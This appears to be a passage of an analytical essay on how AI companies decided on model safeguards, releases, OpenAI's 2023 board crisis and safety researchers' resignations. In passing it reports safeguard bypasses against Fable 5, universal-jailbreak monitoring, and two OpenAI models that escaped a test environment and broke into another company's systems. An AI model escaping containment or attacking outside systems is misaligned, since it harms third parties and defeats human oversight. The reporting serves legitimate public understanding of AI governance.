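In May 2025, a month after OpenAI went ahead with its update despite unclear evidence, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because the evidence was unclear. It was the company's first model with ASL-3 protections. The RSP called for ASL-3 if a model reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove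 them if further tests showed that it did not.

Under ASL-3, classifiers blocked extended help with such weapons, and a wider monitoring program looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of requests. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the weights took up a million megabytes and a thief could send out only one megabyte per second unnoticed, copying them would take more than eleven days.

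Anthropic had begun this work before it needed to. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that models in the near future might (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Nine months after the launch, Holden Karnofsky discussed the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his personal views. He had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomized trial. He called this situation, where a company can't show that the risk is either low or high, the "grey zone".

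Karnofsky's statement shows that the decision depended heavily on how Anthropic had written its rule. If the RSP had required ASL-3 only after proof of danger, Opus 4 could have stayed at the lower tier for at least those nine months, with the same test results. The statement does not show that the protections were a mistake, since Karnofsky did not claim that Anthropic could now prove the risk was low.

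The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 supports the technical lens. The company and the policy were the same, but the evidence for Opus 4 was less reassuring, and the decision changed. However, Anthropic also had the protections ready by May. Without them, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or argue harder that the model was safe enough at the lower tier, and nobody can say which it would have chosen.

Karnofsky's description of the work inside Anthropic is better evidence for the organizational lens. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that cloud companies selling the model applied the same protections. These people had different managers, priorities and views about what was dangerous. The RSP served as a forcing function,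 a public goal that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like it, though he was unsure that the result was worth the effort. He had a reason to think well of such policies because he had helped to invent them. But he was also defending the replacement of this version with a looser one, so praising the earlier version partly weakened his own case.

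The technical and organizational lenses both correctly predicted the protections, but neither predicted the date. The personal lens gave no definite prediction. That would have required identifying someone whose view of the danger decided the matter, but Karnofsky describes a written goal that got people with different views to cooperate.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, although its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not require it to. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Before staff began to use the model widely on February 24, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a precaution the company had never taken before. On April 7 it announced that only selected organizations would get access,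 and only for cyber defense, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the RSP.

Because of that footnote, the organizational and technical lenses lead to different predictions in this case, though they agreed about Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded in its RSP review that catastrophic risks remained low, and it had never before published a system card for a model without releasing the model generally. An analyst using the organizational lens, and so relying on the company's routines, would have wrongly predicted another general release. An analyst using the technical lens would have predicted a restriction, provided the model really was much better at hacking than earlier ones.

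Outside testing at least partly confirmed this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews all the public evidence the research group could find and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

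The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited software library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, defenders would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The review came out two months after Anthropic's decision, so it cannot show what the company knew in April, but it does make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger.

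Critics proposed commercial motives for the restriction. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports one theory, that Mythos Preview was expensive to run and Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. On this theory, later deals for more computing power explain the general release in June. A shortage may well have reduced what Anthropic lost by restricting the model. But capacity was still tight in June, and Anthropic responded by limiting how long subscribers could use the new model at no extra cost. It could have rationed Mythos Preview in April too. A shortage alone does not explain why Anthropic shut out the public completely and limited its partners to defensive work.

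Another theory is that the warnings were advertising. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release", which would have started with GPT-2 in 2019, before Anthropic existed. The pattern is real, but it would look the same if developers had been sincerely worried and had later found adequate safeguards. The theory would be more convincing if independent testers had found nothing special about the model. Publicity may still have been a welcome side effect or even an additional motive.

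A smaller jump in hacking ability would probably have led to a general release. The personal lens also predicted a restriction, since people who worry about dangerous AI are likely to hold back a model that alarms them. But showing that their convictions were decisive would require an example of leaders with other convictions who released a similar model freely. OpenAI is the obvious comparison, but it too gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The technical lens therefore predicted the decision correctly. The personal lens did too but added little to the explanation, and none of the lenses predicted the date.

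### Releasing Claude Fable 5

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It had classifiers to detect requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival's model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic released a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to the Glasswing partners.

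Anthropic had set the condition for this release in April, when it said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it said they could. Outside hackers, offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, had searched for over 1,000 hours and found none. But testers at AISI had made progress toward one in a short initial trial. Anthropic thought such jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

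The technical lens correctly predicted a release once the safeguards had improved, but it explains the timing less well. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too much. It diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model and planned to narrow the filters later. Neither safety nor speed alone explains this decision. Anthropic could have kept the model restricted while AISI continued its work, but it chose to release it with filters that gave customers a reason to complain on the first day.

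Anthropic had also moved staff from several teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of people working on the safeguards. That supports the organizational lens, which predicts that a company that depends on selling models will find the staff to get one ready for sale. The lens correctly predicted the release, but it could not have predicted the June 9 date, because no deadline was public beforehand. If testers had found a universal jailbreak in May, the technical lens would have predicted a delay, while the organizational lens would have predicted a launch with even broader filters.

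In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that AI companies need direct access to users and their data, and that Anthropic's safety measures often serve this need. He pointed to a new rule that the company would keep all customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days. Anthropic said this was necessary to detect attacks and that it would not train models on the data. Thompson thought the company's people sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously, and that this belief leads them to see profitable decisions as duties.

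His best evidence was a safeguard that Anthropic soon changed. At launch, Fable 5 was meant to give less effective help to anyone building a rival frontier model, without telling them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. After criticism, it switched to passing such requests openly to the older model. A belief that others should not build frontier models would explain the hidden limit, but so would an ordinary wish to hinder competitors. Neither motive was needed to predict the release itself, and the personal lens gave no definite prediction of it.

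On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models could find the same flaws. The order was not Anthropic's decision, so it is not evidence for or against any lens on the company's behavior.

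*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still chose to train a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Since Anthropic considered the danger minor, the new filter makes more sense as a way to get the model back than as a response to that danger. The company had announced the goal of getting the model back on the day of the order, so the technical lens can fairly include it. If the government had dropped the matter, Anthropic probably wouldn't have changed the filter.

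The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so the evaluators could test the models and the safeguards before a broad release.

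## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return. Nobody has reported that the directors learned anything reassuring about him in those four days, so the dismissal and the reversal may need separate explanations.

### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

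OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money and pay investors a capped profit, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in the company.

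David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the duties of a nonprofit board in court in 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A nonprofit has a mission and no owners. Its directors choose and evaluate the chief executive, who handles daily management. They may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid witness for an opponent of OpenAI, but OpenAI's own review also concluded that the board had the power to dismiss Altman.

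The directors could fire Altman, but they had much less control over what OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied computing power, and the board could not make it invest again. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire, which went through more than 200 court documents, reports that a 2019 agreement let Microsoft block a merger, a dissolution or a change in OpenAI's structure. Employees, including the researchers, could leave whenever they liked.

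In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, the chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research center at Georgetown University.

### From November 17 to November 21

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman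 as chairman. They expected him to stay as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

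Employees then wrote to the board, threatening to join the Microsoft subsidiary. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that more than 750 signed within days. Murati's name came first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too. On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

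### The outside review and *Musk v. OpenAI*

As part of the settlement, OpenAI put Taylor and Summers in charge of an investigation (OpenAI, 2023). They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself (OODAloop, 2024).

The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted in good faith and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. This finding concerns what the directors believed and doesn't establish whether Altman had misled them. The review also found that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers had joined the board on terms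 that Altman accepted, which is a reason to treat the summary with some caution.

More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. He accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Field (2026) explained that two claims missed the legal deadline and a third failed along with them. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked it to decide whether the directors had judged Altman correctly.

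Still, the case made public a large number of text messages and emails from 2023, along with testimony under oath. The messages are useful because they predate the outcome, though Musk's lawyers chose many of them to help his case. The testimony came more than two years later, from people with a lot at stake. Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by then, and Sutskever estimated his at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

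### Whether the board had seen a dangerous model

*OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Shear denied within days that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, as many outsiders had first guessed. WilmerHale also ruled out product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. These accounts count against the simplest technical explanation, that the directors had learned of an alarming new AI ability and removed an executive who wanted to press ahead. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

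Safety did play a less direct role. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed risky releases. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal staff had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip this review. Sutskever passed the allegation on to the independent directors, but testified that he had heard it only from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the review. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

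If Murati's account is right, the complaint would be valid even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless. Musk's lawyer put her account to Schizer as a hypothetical, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

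This suggests a better technical explanation. The directors had to supervise a technology they expected to become more dangerous, and they depended on the chief executive for information. If they could not rely on him, replacing him before the danger grew was a reasonable way to serve the mission. But the same reasoning should have led them to consider how staff and investors would react. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The technical explanation identifies a sensible motive for the dismissal, but it doesn't explain why the directors did so little to make the plan work.

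### Loss of trust in Altman

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

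At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most of the screenshots in the document came from her. He sent it as a disappearing email to the independent directors alone, because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

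Murati's complaints predated the document. In September 2022 she wrote to Altman that constant panic about projects and people was creating chaos. In testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said her concern was that he told one person one thing and another the opposite. She described her criticisms as "completely management related", which is hard to reconcile with her own account of the safety review.

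Two independent directors, Toner and McCauley, learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. McCauley found that "extremely concerning". Toner was not surprised, because she was used to knowing little, but she thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting its mission. Altman said the board had talked about a chat product for months and the launch was a research preview of existing technology, though he admitted he had probably not emailed the directors about it.

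The dispute over the board's lack of notice about ChatGPT's launch is organizational, because a rule requiring notice would have prevented it whoever was in charge. But the board had tolerated the surprise for nearly a year, so an analyst using the organizational lens to predict from the board's routines would have wrongly expected it to keep complaining and leave Altman in place.

The accounts from Altman's side are also personal. ABC7 News reported that he blamed "misunderstandings" and called himself honest and trustworthy. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed colleagues during the crisis that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). In court, Nadella mentioned possible "jealousies". Neither Scott nor Nadella took part in the board's discussions, and both wanted Altman back. Their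 explanation doesn't rule out the directors', since a person can resent a colleague and still be right that he lies.

The strongest evidence for the personal lens is the vote. Four of the six directors wanted Altman out. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three, and Altman would almost certainly have stayed. A chief scientist with other convictions, or on better terms with Altman, could have kept him in the job even with OpenAI's technology and procedures unchanged. The personal lens explains the dismissal well, and someone who had read Sutskever's document would have been able to use it to predict the outcome. But only insiders knew how Sutskever felt, so the lens would have been of little use to an outside observer.

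### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had chosen Mira Murati as Altman's successor without finding out whether she would defend their decision. In their statement they anticipated a "seamless transition", but Murati had less than a day's notice and soon backed Altman. Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". However, Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati stood by her criticisms but supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

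Shear was no more committed. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candor. In a second statement on Sunday, the directors accused Altman of a "lack of transparency" but again gave no example.

The directors had reason to keep their plan secret, because a warning to Microsoft or the staff might have reached Altman and given him time to organize support. That reason disappeared when they dismissed him at noon on Friday, but they still published no evidence. The evidence may not have been ready to publish, since Sutskever had not checked it with most of the people it named. He later said the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

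The employees had financial reasons to want a settlement. Many held shares that would be theirs only if they stayed, and some expected to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that the turmoil put in doubt. Microsoft estimated that taking on the staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. That is an average of about $33 million each for 750 people, though individual amounts would have varied enormously.

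Money did not start the revolt, however. Scott wrote that weekend, before Nadella's public offer, that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and to say they would resign. The offer made their threat much more believable by reducing what they would lose. An employee who resigned alone would have lost shares and colleagues, but hundreds who left together for Microsoft could keep their team, their leader and perhaps most of their money. Nadella had his own reason to make the offer, since the employees might otherwise go to Microsoft's competitors.

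Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger anyway. Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and Toner answered that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission.

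Her reported answer is more reasonable than it sounds, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company that endangers people. But after Nadella's offer, if Altman did not return, most of the researchers would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have no authority over them. Bringing Altman back without a board seat, with D'Angelo still a director and an investigation under way, would keep some oversight. This is a respectable technical explanation of the reversal, but it depends on facts about staff, shares and Microsoft, and nobody had produced new evidence about Altman's honesty.

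The organizational lens would have been a better guide to the outcome than the other two. By the evening of November 17 it was public knowledge that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on researchers whom other companies wanted to hire. From those facts, an analyst would have predicted that a board with no plan for keeping Microsoft's support or the researchers would have to compromise, though not that it would do so by Tuesday. An analyst using the personal lens would have predicted that four people who distrusted Altman enough to dismiss him would hold firm. That prediction still looked right early on Monday, when Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi".

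### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after dismissing Altman. He testified in court that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed and had not been worried about his own shares, though nobody can check whether he was worried about them. He did not say he had changed his mind about Altman's character.

The reason he gave for his reversal was about consequences, although the reversal looks personal. He voted to dismiss Altman when he thought the staff would accept a new leader, then supported Altman's return after he saw that they would leave. Another person who wanted OpenAI to survive might well have done the same.

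Sutskever's change of side also mattered less than his original vote. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the three independent directors could still outvote him. But they lost the support of the only director who worked at OpenAI every day. Murati clearly thought this was important. On Monday morning she told Scott that the board was close to resigning because of Sutskever's signature.

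### Who chose the new directors

On Tuesday Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about candidates for the new board. In an unredacted version of the messages that GeekWire described, Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Greene and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

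Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no seat. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both may be right, because Microsoft could not veto everyone it disliked. Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky", but Greene did not get one. According to California Insider, Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included replacing the directors who had dismissed him.

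When the lawyer asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left in late 2024, testified that the new directors' lack of safety experience had worried her.

In March 2024 the board gave Altman back his seat and elected three more directors. Nadella had suggested one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which let employees raise complaints like Murati's without going through a colleague.

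## Why safety staff leave and what their departures show

Ilya Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. He and Jan Leike had led the company's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team within days of their resignations. Other researchers have since left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. How strongly a resignation suggests that a lab has neglected safety depends on why the person left and what they were free to say, though critics tend to treat each one as proof.

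### The Superalignment team and its computing pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team with four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI. Existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, which they would not be able to do for a system far smarter than they were. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at this research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI therefore promised computing power as well as staff, dedicating 20% of what it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

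OpenAI promised the team a fixed total of computing power but set no schedule for providing it. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that its members never learned whether they would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team could have expected 20,000 chips, 5,000, or as few as 1,000 in its first year. On the least generous reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 and still kept its word. The company also wrote that it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could arguably have counted their computing power toward the 20%.

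About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

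These sources were anonymous, but Leike backed their account under his own name. On May 15, 2024, he posted only "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o that same week. The company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other groups.

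In his farewell, Sutskever, by contrast, said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The two men had led the same team and left in the same week, so reading only one of their farewells would give the wrong idea of how the team's leaders saw the company.

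Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said the company was changing its method, to focus on testing models under development rather than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the case for spreading safety researchers across the company, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A change of method could justify closing the team, but it is a poor explanation for months of refused requests while the pledge still stood. Altman and Brockman also offered it only after Leike had complained.

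The organizational lens explains the refusals better. Five of Kahn's sources said the refusals became more frequent after the board crisis, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had a public promise but no reserved budget, and had to compete for chips every quarter. By December 2023 outsiders knew that Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and had lost his board seat. An analyst could have predicted from this that his team would do badly in the next budget round. An analyst using the technical lens would have wrongly predicted that OpenAI would fund work it had called critical to its mission.

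### Exit agreements that put equity at risk

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned by staying long enough. The news site Vox had just described an agreement, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, quit after gradually losing trust in OpenAI's leaders and did not sign.

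Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published internal documents, one of which Altman had signed, Business Insider reported. That document, from April 2023, set up the holding company that managed employees' equity and gave it very broad powers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that he did know about the provision. A chief executive may sign incorporation papers without reading every clause, so the signature is stronger evidence that he was responsible for the terms than that he knew about them.

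On May 23, less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, keeping the ban only where it bound both sides (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)).

Until then, an honest complaint might have cost a departing employee a fortune, while a friendly farewell carried no financial risk. Friendly statements that people made on leaving OpenAI before that date are therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied, and their silence is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's terms could have made people speak less freely after they left, although it is usually reasonable to assume the opposite of former employees.

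### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A credible threat of exit makes voice stronger, as it did when OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. But actual departures can weaken it, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and fewer critics remain.

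Something like this happened to the Superalignment team. After its leaders resigned, nobody at OpenAI had the job of holding the company to the 20% pledge. Leike seems to have seen the difficulty, since he ended his posts by appealing to the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

Rosie Campbell resigned because OpenAI was ending her team, whereas Leike's resignation helped to end one. A simple count of resignations would not show this difference. Campbell belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which was particularly concerned that a few companies might gain too much power, according to The Mendocino Voice. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her that it would dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left (Piedmont Exedra).

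Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026. He had joined in August 2023, and he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at the company, which he said faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most (The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*). In his best-known sentences, he did not name a decision he thought was wrong, and he was worried about a series of connected world crises, of which AI was only one. Many commentators nevertheless guessed that compromises on safety had driven him out (Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026)). Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers working on safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic had left within the same week, though the two resignations need not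 have a common cause.

### The employee letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The signers' main concern was AI that does AI research, which they warned might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They also warned that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

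The AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

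The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several of the company's co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

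thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a rough count that puts the signers at about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The count compares names on the letter with staff numbers on LinkedIn, which include recruiters and salespeople, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

Hirschman would have called signing the letter "voice", but it was an unusually safe way to speak up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and an Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive. The letter made its request to the government, so the companies did not have to change anything. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the mild wording hid how dangerous many experts think AI is. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger, but argued that stronger wording would have attracted fewer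 signatures.

Others suspected the signers of seeking rules that would protect their employers, or of advertising the power of their employers' products. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He could vouch only for people he knew, but a wish to publicize one's employer would not explain why employees of rival companies signed the same text, or why nearly a quarter of the entries on the first day were anonymous. The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common among people who have not resigned.

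### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

One of the Anthropic signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned six weeks later. He announced it on X on September 8, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)). Coxon was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.

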